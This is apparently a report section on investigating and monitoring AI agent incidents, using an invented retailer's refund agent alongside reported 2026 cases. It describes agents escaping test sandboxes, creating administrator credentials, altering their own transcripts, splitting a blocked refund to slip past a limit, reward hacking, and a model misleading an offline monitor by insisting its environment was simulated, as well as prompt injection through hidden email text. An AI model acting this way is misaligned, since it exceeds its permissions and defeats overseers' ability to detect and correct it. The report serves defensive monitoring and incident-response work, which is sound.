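One incident can have causes of all three kinds. If hidden text in an email leads an agent to issue a refund, the text is a contextual factor, a harness that passes on invisible text is a system factor, and the model's failure to treat the text as a stranger's instruction is a cognitive error. The retailer could address any of these causes.

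The framework also distinguishes errors that look identical from outside. An agent that refunds the coat instead of the scarf may have overlooked the scarf, assumed that the hole was in the coat, decided not to ask, or chosen the scarf and then sent the wrong order number. If the agent had to name the item as well as the order, the payment system could catch the wrong order number, but not the other three errors.

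These are hypotheses, and testing them requires records. Ezell and colleagues used public information to apply the framework to EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. They couldn't tell whether the model had confused the hidden commands with the user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They would have needed the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage, so the framework is better used as a checklist of records to keep than as a proven method of diagnosis.

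### One refund, field by field

The table shows how the retailer might record the agent's request to refund the $100 coat. All the values are invented.

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Run and parent identifiers | Step 4 of run 58213, which email 20917 started | Which records belong together |
| User | Sender's address; not logged in | Who asked |
| Agent identity | The refund agent's own account; Dana owns it | Which agent acted |
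| Model and settings | Exact model version, temperature (how much its output varies) | Which version acted |
| Instructions and harness | Prompt version 31, harness version 4.2 | Which version acted |
| Inputs, each with its source | Original email, from outside; orders 4417 and 4418, from the retailer's database; returns policy, version 12 | What the agent had read |
| Tool call and arguments | Issue refund: order 4417, $100, "item damaged" | What the agent did |
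| Permission decision | Payment rule 7 allowed it: within the $100 limit, no human approval | What authority it had, and whether a control intervened |
| Result | Payment system accepted the request; no error | What the agent did |
| State before and after | Order 4417 went from "delivered" to "refunded" | What changed |
| Time | Request at 14:02:11.48, result at 14:02:11.95 | The order of events |

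The complete trace has an entry like this for each of the run's five tool calls. An order record comes from the retailer's database, but the delivery note inside it comes from whoever typed it at checkout, so the two need different source labels. A result of "accepted" may mean only that the payment system received the request. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend recording a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it.

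The retailer should record refusals as well as approvals. Suppose the agent requests a $140 refund, the payment system refuses, and the agent then requests $70 twice. Each payment is within the limit, so only the record of the refused request shows that the agent got around it. Goli warns about agents that treat a block as a reason to find another route.

The version fields are most useful when the investigator looks at many refunds together. If bad refunds rise from 10 a day to 60 on the day prompt version 31 goes live, the new prompt is the obvious thing to suspect, but no single trace would show the increase.

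### What the trace can and cannot settle

The traces of the honest complaint and the planted instruction would differ mainly in the input field, provided it holds the original email, including any invisible text. The model's reasoning may also help distinguish them, for example if it refers to a manager's approval that isn't in the visible message.

The trace also contains what the retailer needs to rerun the agent with and without the hidden text. The retailer has to restore the same model version, settings and instructions, and give the agent the recorded tool results instead of letting it call the real tools. If the agent called the real tools, it would see that order 4417 already has a refund, or might pay out another $100.

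A third possible explanation is that a tool call failed. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests stops it from reading the customer's order history. If the refund agent's order lookup had timed out and the agent had guessed, the trace would show an error in that step's result field, and the retailer would need to fix the lookup.

Some cases stay undecided even with a full record:

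- The email is ambiguous and also contains hidden text. Suppose the agent refunds the coat in 14 of 20 reruns with the text and six of 20 without it. The text makes the refund more likely, but the retailer can't tell whether this refund would have happened anyway.
- A customer forwards another shop's marketing email, which has an invisible preview line about an approved refund. Reruns may show that the line caused the payment, but they can't show whether she knew it was there.
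- The agent acted on a note in its memory, and the retailer has deleted the record of the run that wrote the note.
- The developer has withdrawn the model, so nobody can rerun it.

The retailer needs to see the coat to know whether a customer is telling the truth about a hole in it, because the agent's trace is the same either way.

### Model, tool and infrastructure records

The fields in the trace come from several systems. Model-level records hold the text the model received and produced, including its reasoning if the developer makes it available. Tool-level records hold each call, its arguments and its result. Infrastructure records cover logins, network connections and activity on the machines where the agent runs.

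Model-level records are the best evidence of why an agent acted, but poor evidence of what happened. A model may write that it has refunded the scarf when the request named the coat. Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produced the action. They cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about reward hacking could lead them to hide it. The records may also have gaps. The transcripts METR studied after the Hugging Face breach had no times for individual actions, and most of them lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

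Tool-level records show exactly what the agent requested, but not necessarily everything that followed. A call to run a program may be a single line in the log even if the program changes thousands of files. In EchoLeak, the program that displayed Copilot's answer sent the data out, so a log of Copilot's tool calls might not have included the theft. A network record would have shown the request to the attacker's server.

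Infrastructure records can reveal activity that bypasses the agent's tools. Goli describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, and contained the incident within an hour. But these records would be almost useless in the coat example. They would show the same thing whether the agent had misread the email or obeyed a fraudster, because in both cases an approved account would connect to the payment system, as it does thousands of times a day.

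OpenAI now plans to collect all of these more consistently in its research environment. It is setting a common baseline for monitoring identity, networks and the systems that manage its computers, and adding sensors on individual machines. It is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning, which had focused on internal coding, to training and evaluation.

An investigator then has to join the records, matching entries by time if the payment system doesn't receive the run identifier. The retailer's agent makes a tool call every 1.7 seconds on average, so if two systems' clocks differ by five seconds, about three other calls fall in the gap. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists fragmented logging among the main barriers to monitoring. The report, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, draws on three workshops and 87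 papers. It collects experts' views but doesn't measure how common each problem is.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The coat refund is a functionality problem if the agent misread the email and a security problem if someone planted the text. The retailer can't know which until it examines the trace. If each category has its own team and its own logs, the functionality team may have the order history while the security team has the original email, and neither will be able to explain the refund.

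### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Records from different companies' software are easier to join if they describe the same event in the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, is writing conventions for agents. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a link to the operation that triggered it. One span covers the agent's run, and others cover its model calls and tool calls. The links connect these spans into a trace.

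OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* can be used now, but its status is still "Development". In June 2026, the project moved its generative AI conventions into a separate repository so that they could change on their own schedule. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the new repository had no official release as of August 21.

Names and structures have kept changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider, conventions for the Model Context Protocol and a new way of dividing up agent spans. OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing software not to switch to newer conventions by default. Two of the retailer's tools could therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for one name would miss entries recorded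 under the other.

The default settings may cause more trouble than the names. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that the conventions cover the model used and the number of tokens, but include the full content of prompts, tool calls and tool results only if the user opts in. This protects customers' privacy, but a retailer using the default settings would know that its agent had read something and called a tool without having a copy of the email in the trace. The retailer would probably also have to add its own fields for the permission decision and the state of the order, since none of the changes that Greptime lists covers them.

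### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own records can destroy evidence because an attacker instructs it to, or simply because it deletes old files to free up disk space. METR found that agents had made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, while OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors used.

The Frontier Model Forum considers the harness a natural place for logging because the agent's actions pass through it. However, a coding agent's harness may run on the same machine as the commands the agent executes, so it is worth keeping a second record elsewhere. For example, the retailer's payment system could keep its own list of refunds. The harness and the payment system could both send each entry immediately to separate storage, using accounts the agent can't access.

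The store could number the entries and attach a code to each one, computed with a secret key, as Alice did with her message to Bob. An altered entry would no longer match its code, and a deleted one would leave a gap in the numbers. Neither measure detects an entry that was already false when it arrived, so the retailer should also check that every refund in the payment system matches a tool call in the harness's log. A refund with no matching call means either that the log is incomplete or that someone else has used the agent's credential.

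### Privacy, retention and cost

Detailed logs put customers' privacy at risk. Replacing a customer's name with a random identifier only partly protects her, because times and details can still reveal who she is, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. For example, if a log showed that someone in a small village had returned a wedding dress, neighbours who read it could probably recognise her.

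Deleting records sooner reduces this risk but may leave investigators nothing to examine. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. The researchers recommend a default period that a developer can extend to investigate an incident, and longer storage for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions.

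Thirty days looks short compared with how long it took to discover some incidents in 2026. Anthropic took from January to August to discover an attack by one of its models. Goli describes another case, in which an OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on June 18. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, did not hear about it until September 10. If the agency had deleted its logs after 30 days, the relevant ones would have been gone for almost eight weeks by then.

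The retailer could keep the full text for six months and the identifiers, versions, amounts and permission decisions for several years, with an exception for any run under investigation. After six months, it could still count bad refunds by prompt version, but it could no longer tell whether the agent had misread an email or followed an instruction planted in it. If the retailer also kept a short code computed from each email, it could check whether a copy that a customer later produced matched the email the agent had read.

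Storage is cheap for an agent like this. If each run produces 30 kilobytes of text, 10,000 runs a day produce 300 megabytes, or about 110 gigabytes a year. Reading the records costs far more. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free API credits in six days, mostly to have a model analyse the agents' transcripts and messages. Participants in the NIST workshops also said that long agent tasks were particularly expensive. Goli advises matching the record to the risk, with much less telemetry for an agent that summarises public documents than for one that can move money.

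### Records in other organisations' hands

The retailer holds only part of the evidence. It has the email and the tool calls, but perhaps only the model's developer can see the full reasoning or knows what changed in the latest version. The courier knows when it switched its date format. Ezell and colleagues note that there is no dedicated, secure system for sharing such material, and that uncertainty about liability can discourage organisations from reporting incidents in full. Public incident databases rely mainly on news articles and voluntary submissions, so they rarely contain logs.

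Reporters also need to know the cause of a problem to choose the right reporting channel. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" For the coat refund, the retailer might need the developer's records to decide where to report it.

Organisations can connect their records without sharing everything in them, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did when they matched stolen credentials and a server address. Standard identifiers for agents, which Rao and colleagues describe as immature, would make such matches less dependent on luck. The retailer could send its run identifier with every request to the courier and the payment company, so that each could find the right entries without seeing the customer's email. The three companies would also need to agree on how long to keep those entries. If the courier deletes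 its logs after a week, nobody will be able to find out in May which date format it used in April.

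## How monitors detect harmful actions

The retailer can use a good trace to explain a bad refund after paying it, but needs a monitor to stop the refund, or at least notice it before a customer does. A monitor is a rule, classifier or model that examines the agent's activity and raises an alert or blocks an action.

### From event to decision

A monitor examines an event, usually a tool call and some of the record around it. Suppose a retailer's agent asks to refund $100 on an order. A rule checks a yes-or-no condition, such as whether the amount exceeds the price paid. A classifier gives the call a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for calls that look more harmful. The retailer might set thresholds that block calls scoring 0.9 or more, alert a member of staff to those scoring from 0.6 up to 0.9, and keep the rest for later review. If the refund request scored 0.7, the refund would go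 out and a member of staff would get an alert.

A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of harm only if the retailer has checked that about 70% of calls with that score turn out to be harmful. Lowering the threshold for stopping a call catches more harmful calls but also stops more legitimate ones. The retailer could set a lower threshold for refunds than for parcel tracking, because a harmful refund that gets through costs more.

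### Four kinds of monitor

The examples in the table are invented.

| Monitor | Example at the retailer | Accident it could catch | Attack it could catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Refuse any refund above the price paid | The agent refunds $100 for a $12 scarf | Hidden text demands $100 for the same scarf | Harm that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Anomaly detection | Alert when hourly refunds reach twice their usual level | A mistyped returns policy | A fraudster's 500 emails | A single bad refund |
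| Classifier that sees actions | Compare each tool call with the customer's request | A refund for the wrong item | An address lookup that the request didn't call for | A normal-looking action taken for a bad reason |
| Model that reads reasoning and actions | Read the whole run, including the agent's reasoning | The agent writes that it is guessing which item is damaged | The agent cites an approval that it found in hidden text | Harm that the agent's reasoning explains away |

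Anthropic points out that blocking a dangerous action works whatever caused it, so a monitor doesn't have to identify the cause. Some monitors look for only one cause. For example, Anthropic also scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them, but this doesn't help when the agent misreads an ordinary email.

Some security specialists prefer fixed rules to models. Willison wrote in March 2026 that he was unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature", and that he preferred a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends fixed checks that allow, block or escalate an action before it runs, because a model's reasoning can't override them. Such checks work well for limits that someone can state exactly, like a maximum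 refund, but they can't replace judgments that depend on interpreting text, such as working out from a customer's email whether the coat or the scarf has a hole.

Anomaly detection flags departures from normal activity, so a January rush of returned presents could set off the retailer's refund alarm. Tripwires avoid this problem because they are decoys that legitimate work has no reason to touch. OpenAI is adding them to its research environment. The retailer could create a fake customer record and raise an alert whenever the agent opens it. The alert would be worth investigating whether the agent opened the record by mistake or on a stranger's instructions.

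Other monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Suppose the refund agent enters "item damaged" for a customer who only sounds annoyed. The tool call looks normal, but the reasoning may reveal the motive. A monitor that checks only actions can block a harmful one even if the reasoning is misleading. Anthropic calls the two approaches complementary. While designing the classifier for auto mode, it found that including the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. The classifier missed the fewest of these when given only tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

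### Why most alerts are false

Suppose five of the retailer's 50,000 daily tool calls are seriously harmful, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger. (This leaves out the ten or so ordinary refund mistakes a day.) A monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones:

- real alerts: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 a day
- false alerts: 49,995 × 0.005 ≈ 250 a day

Staff would get about 254 alerts a day, of which four or five would be real. In general, if a fraction p of calls is harmful, the monitor catches a fraction s of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, then

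share of alerts that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here, 1.8% of alerts, or one in 57, are real. Checking every alert for five minutes would take 21 hours a day, and a reviewer tired from 50 false alerts might well dismiss the real one.

Catching every harmful call would hardly help, since it would add only one real alert every two days. Reducing false alarms would help much more. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless calls.

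Harmful actions may be even rarer than in this example. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often the company's monitoring found various kinds of misconduct. The model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. These rates exclude anything the monitoring missed, and an output isn't quite the same as a tool call. Still, at a rate of 0.0002%, the retailer would have one harmful call every ten days and about 2,800 false alerts for each real one.

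### Adding a second review

The usual remedy is a second stage like auto mode's, which rechecks whatever the first one flags. Anthropic published results with and without it:

| Test | Fast first stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

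The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms. However, it also dismissed roughly 11% of the overeager actions the first stage had caught, though that sample is small.

If a second stage did equally well on the retailer's alerts, about 12 false alerts and four real ones would remain each day, and checking them would take 80 minutes instead of 21 hours. But the retailer would miss one harmful call a day instead of one every two days. That is probably better than having 254 alerts that nobody reads properly. For an action that could delete the customer database, though, the retailer would do better to block everything the first stage flags and accept the delays.

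### Live blocking and later review

A live monitor can prevent harm, but it has to work quickly and can use only what has happened so far. Offline review takes place after the run, so it can use the full record and a slower model, and its false alarms don't delay customers. It comes too late to stop a harmful action such as a fraudulent refund, but it can still reveal ongoing fraud, and each harmful tool call it finds is a new test case for the live monitor.

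Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some of its high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. After the break-ins by its models, Anthropic built a live classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Sampling saves money but can make rare events very hard to detect. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, describes an offline monitor that examined 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding agents in Anthropic's internal traffic, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools, and 0.02% of the rest. After further filtering, about 50 runs a week reached human reviewers. According to the post, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to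 raise its estimate of misalignment risk were all in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

At that rate, the retailer would review 100 tool calls a day and come across a harmful one about every 100 days. Long attacks are easier to find. If a run contained 1,000 harmful calls and the retailer sampled calls independently, it would have an 86% chance of picking at least one. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to nearly all of its internal use of agents.

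A monitor can't detect harmful actions in activity it never receives, whatever its sampling rate. The same blog post describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of its sub-agents (further agents that it starts to do parts of the work) deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

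Raw records can partly make up for such gaps by letting a company search for misuse later, though too late to stop it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that, for 11 months, disabled both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic still had the conversations, so it later had a model search them for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from people testing the safeguards, and the company found no worrying misuse in those 62.

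### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models was also an offline review. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set in which models also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident. Even a perfect classifier would have missed this incident, because the transcripts had not been selected for review.

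Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A simple first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, kept 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The four incidents involved only seven runs, so even a very accurate reviewer would have raised far more false alarms than real ones. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% on 9.2 million transcripts would mean 920 false flags. Finding the four known incidents again is a reasonable check on the search, but a weak one, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The finding also does not rule out less serious cases, like the false police tip that the company disclosed in October.

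In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's routine monitoring had not detected the open internet connection, and that the company looked for it only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. This is a fair reason to doubt assurances that routine monitoring would detect other problems. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether anyone had noticed unexpected network traffic before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. An alert for any outside connection would have been enough to detect the problem, since the tests were supposed to have none.

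### Tests on past incidents

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents that it had studied in depth.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifiers for hacking | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions |
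| Offline monitor that reads reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the run | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

Anthropic reports that the live monitors caught the behaviour "reliably", but gives no rates. It built the monitors in response to these incidents, so they had an advantage over monitors designed for other purposes.

The hacking classifiers, which normally stop customers from using Claude to attack others, are also less informative than they look. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so they would also have stopped a well-behaved model. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and one flag is enough to end a session. But these flags aren't clear evidence of misbehavior, because a model doing the exercise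 properly also has to hack its target. Anthropic leaves the classifiers and auto mode off during hacking tests because they flag so much.

Anthropic concluded that auto mode would have stopped two of the three attacks. When Anthropic let the models continue after a block, Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Auto mode mostly failed to stop the internal research model, perhaps because auto mode was instructed not to block the intended parts of a hacking exercise and the run looked like one.

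The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing in its reasoning that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50% of the actions. By contrast, the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it in its reasoning.

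An organisation could therefore run such a monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises a flag. This would cost more and produce more false alarms, but it would have caught all three incidents. Anthropic has added another offline classifier for this kind of incident and plans to make its existing monitor harder to mislead.

OpenAI similarly says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have caught the early activity in the Hugging Face breach and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or the false-alarm rate, so the results don't show how well auto-review distinguishes dangerous actions from harmless ones.

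Paging staff earlier might not have changed the outcome. The on-call staff had let the test continue after the June 27 alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts that alert among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Anthropic had a comparable problem in training, where its monitors flagged flawed tasks but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives. Replaying a transcript through a monitor tests whether the monitor raises an alert, but not how people respond to it.

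Replay results also hold only if the agent doesn't tamper with the monitor. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the agents had read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert. And companies can replay only the incidents they have discovered, which are likely to be easier to detect than the others. Success on known incidents therefore probably overstates the share of all incidents a monitor would catch.

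### Monitoring in ordinary use

Tests on everyday work give a better idea of how common false alarms are. At the payroll company Gusto, auto mode blocks at least one action in about 10% of Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But those blocks could just as well be false alarms. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions would contain a false block even if each session had only about 26 actions. A false block is usually a small nuisance, because the agent learns why the action was blocked and tries another approach.

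Miss rates depend heavily on the task. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test built from four system-administration tasks, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service, with instructions that varied in specificity and risk. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions labelled dangerous, or 81%, compared with 17% in Anthropic's sample of overeager actions. It also blocked 19.8% of the safe actions. Another Claude model did most of the labelling, with some human checks, so a different judge might have labelled some actions differently.

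The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode's fixed rules had already let them through. Fixed rules like these are deterministic, as Willison would like, but they can be consistently wrong about which actions are safe.

Other tests measure how well monitors catch attacks. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened auto mode. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because an updated monitor can miss attacks that the previous version caught, operators should rerun old tests as well as new ones after an update.

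In another test Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs attempted 720 prompt injections against each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But without auto mode or any other added safeguard, the average success rate was only 0.09%, less than one success per model, so the monitor had almost nothing to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about monitoring. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% with auto-review, although Codex's sandbox may account for some of the difference.

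These monitors take relatively little compute to run. Auto mode uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call. Its first stage outputs a single token, and the second can reuse almost all of the first stage's processing. In August, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on several plans for the extra tokens.

For the retailer, reading all 10,000 daily runs once would take about 75 million tokens, or $75 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million. Checking before each tool call would mean rereading the growing transcript, which would roughly triple the cost. Having someone check 254 alerts a day at $25 an hour would cost about $530, so a second stage that removed most of the alerts would soon save more than it cost. Some users still prefer to check actions themselves. An engineer at Gusto told Anthropic, for *Running auto mode in production*, that he turns auto mode off for work on live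 infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand.

Before letting its monitor block calls, the retailer could have it only raise alerts for a few weeks and count how many are false. Misses are much harder to count. If the monitor misses one harmful call every two days, staff checking unflagged calls at random would have to read about 100,000 to find one. The retailer would instead have to run made-up harmful calls through the monitor, and how well the resulting miss rate reflected real use would depend on how realistic those calls were.

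## Responding to an incident

At 10:00 a.m., a monitor shows that the refund agent has paid 300 refunds in the past hour instead of the usual 125. Dana, the support manager, opens ten of them and finds six that paid the $100 maximum for no good reason. A new version of the agent's instructions went live at 8:45. Several of the emails also contain the same odd sentence about a "priority resolution code". The extra refunds could come from a faulty update or from fraud, and they may be costing the retailer $17,500 an hour.

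### The first half-hour

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) give NIST's general guidance on cybersecurity incidents in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3). They recommend first confirming that an incident has occurred, then estimating how severe and urgent it is. The factors they suggest include how badly the incident disrupts operations, what data it affects, whether the organisation can recover and who the attacker is. Dana can estimate most of these without knowing the cause.

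She should then stop every copy of the agent and cancel any payments still waiting in a queue. A half-hour pause would delay about 60 genuine refunds, while letting the agent continue could cost another $8,750. Disabling only the refund tool would let the agent keep answering questions about deliveries, but a full stop is safer until she knows more, because if someone has hijacked the agent, it could also be sending out customers' addresses.

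Stopping the agent doesn't help if someone has stolen its credential and is sending requests directly, so the payment system should also stop accepting that credential. If the cause is a faulty update, the retailer has lost only the few minutes it takes to issue a new credential. The retailer should stop the agent's runs before revoking the credential, because an agent that suddenly loses access may look for another way to finish its task.

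The retailer can pause the agent before copying evidence, because pausing it and keeping its saved state destroys very little. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends copying evidence before containment, but taken literally, this would let the agent keep paying out money during the copying. The retailer needs the copies before it resets the agent's memory or restores the old instructions. The copies should include the model's raw outputs, because the model may respond differently if it is run again.

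Nelson and colleagues add that responders should record their own actions. Many incidents don't need formal chain-of-custody records, which show who has handled each piece of evidence. The retailer should probably keep them anyway until it can rule out a prosecution.

### Finding the other affected runs

Nelson and colleagues warn that an incident may continue elsewhere if an organisation checks only the systems it knows are affected. The retailer should examine every refund since 8:45 and search several weeks of earlier emails for the same odd sentence. It should also check any other agent that uses the same instructions, memory or credential.

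The search may reveal the cause. Suppose that, under the old instructions, 60 emails with the sentence led to one bad refund. Since the update, 210 such emails have led to 180 bad refunds, while 520 emails without the sentence have led to none. Almost all the bad refunds occurred when the sentence was combined with the new instructions. Most likely, the new instructions created a weakness and a fraudster found it, so the retailer has to deal with both the weakness and the fraudster.

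If the bad refunds had been spread evenly across all emails since 8:45, the update alone would be the likely cause. If the sentence had worked equally well under the old instructions, the retailer could leave the update in place and concentrate on the fraud. Either way, it can check its conclusion by removing the sentence from some of the emails and rerunning them.

### Where the repairs differ

| Step | Faulty update | Fraud |
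|---|---|---|
| Remove the cause | Restore the old instructions, or change the model or the task | Block the senders, delete any text they planted in memory or customer records, and close the route they used |
| Check the old credential | Confirm that only the agent used it | Trace every use of it, including on other systems |
| Deal with the money | Ask customers to return it, or let them keep it | Dispute the payments and report the fraud to the police |
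| Warn others | Tell the harness maker or model developer, if its product contributed | Send the wording to the payment company and other retailers |
| Test the repair | Replay ordinary emails | Replay the fraudster's emails and variations on them |

If the cause is fraud, the retailer might also consider letting the attacker continue for a while to learn more. Nelson and colleagues describe redirecting intruders to a sandbox and watching them, but advise consulting lawyers first and warn that the delay can be dangerous. If a faulty update caused the incident, there is no attacker to watch, so the retailer would gain nothing by leaving the agent running with real money.

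When the fault is in the model itself, the retailer can switch to another model, but only the developer can change the training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic returned to an earlier version and changed the training tasks so that the model wouldn't learn the same habit again.

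Before restarting the refund agent, the retailer can replay recorded emails through the repaired version, using a fake payment tool. If 3,000 ordinary emails produce no wrong refunds, the true error rate for such emails is probably below 0.1%, at 95% confidence. This is weak evidence that the agent can resist fraud, because the next attacker will use different wording. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases with extra monitoring, so the agent might begin with 5% of emails and a $20 refund limit.

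Anthropic also restarted work in phases after its models broke into outside systems during tests. It briefly paused its internal hacking tests and resumed them after adding live monitoring and moving the high-risk tests to stronger isolation. It paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and at the end of August some were still waiting for a manual review.

### How the two guides compare

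The NIST guidance applies to any computer system, and the Coalition for Secure AI's framework adapts the same process to AI.

| Step | Nelson and colleagues | Coalition for Secure AI |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Confirm the incident, then rank it by risk | Also classify it by type of AI failure or attack |
| Preserve evidence | Protect the integrity of records | Also keep prompts, raw outputs, model versions and tool calls |
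| Contain | Stop the incident from spreading | Disable tools, reset memory and check permissions |
| Repair | Remove the attacker's access and fix exploited flaws | Also remove poisoned data, change prompts or roll back the model |
| Restart | Restore from clean backups and confirm that systems work | Also try to reproduce the attack |

The guides differ more on what counts as an incident. Nelson and colleagues use a definition from US law, which covers violations of law or security policy and events that jeopardise information or systems "without lawful authority". All seven of their examples involve an attacker. A faulty update that the retailer installed itself might not qualify under this definition, even if it cost more than a fraud. The Coalition for Secure AI also counts unexpected actions by agents, such as closing a curtain because someone said "thanks".

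A retailer whose response plan covers only cybersecurity incidents could lose an hour deciding whether the plan applies. It would do better to activate the plan based on an incident's effect, such as hourly refunds reaching twice their usual level, and determine the cause later.

### What agents add

The refund agent normally makes about 1,000 tool calls in half an hour. A person can't review them as they happen, so the retailer needs a single control that stops all copies of the agent at once. That control also has to override any feature that automatically restarts failed runs.

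Restarting an agent clears its current context but does not remove notes in its memory, comments on customer records or anything the model learned in training. OpenAI had this problem after it rebuilt its package service in July. On July 19, agents using a different model found a signing key and related code that earlier agents had left in the service's storage. The later agents used these to create new administrator credentials, so deleting the earlier agents' accounts would not have kept the later ones out.

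Some actions also can't be undone. Rolling back the model doesn't recover a refund or an address that was disclosed to a stranger. The retailer could reduce the problem by holding each refund for an hour before paying it. Customers would hardly notice the delay, and when the alarm went off, Dana could have cancelled nearly all the bad refunds from the previous hour.

### How OpenAI contained its agents

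OpenAI had to contain thousands of agents on its own network. Early on July 20, it shut down six pods the agents had created, disabled 311 software repositories they had used to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had set up. It stopped the hacking test's active runs and then blocked new ones from starting. It also cut off outbound network access for the research environment where the agents ran and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. The agents had stored files on an outside service, and OpenAI arranged to preserve those files before removing them.

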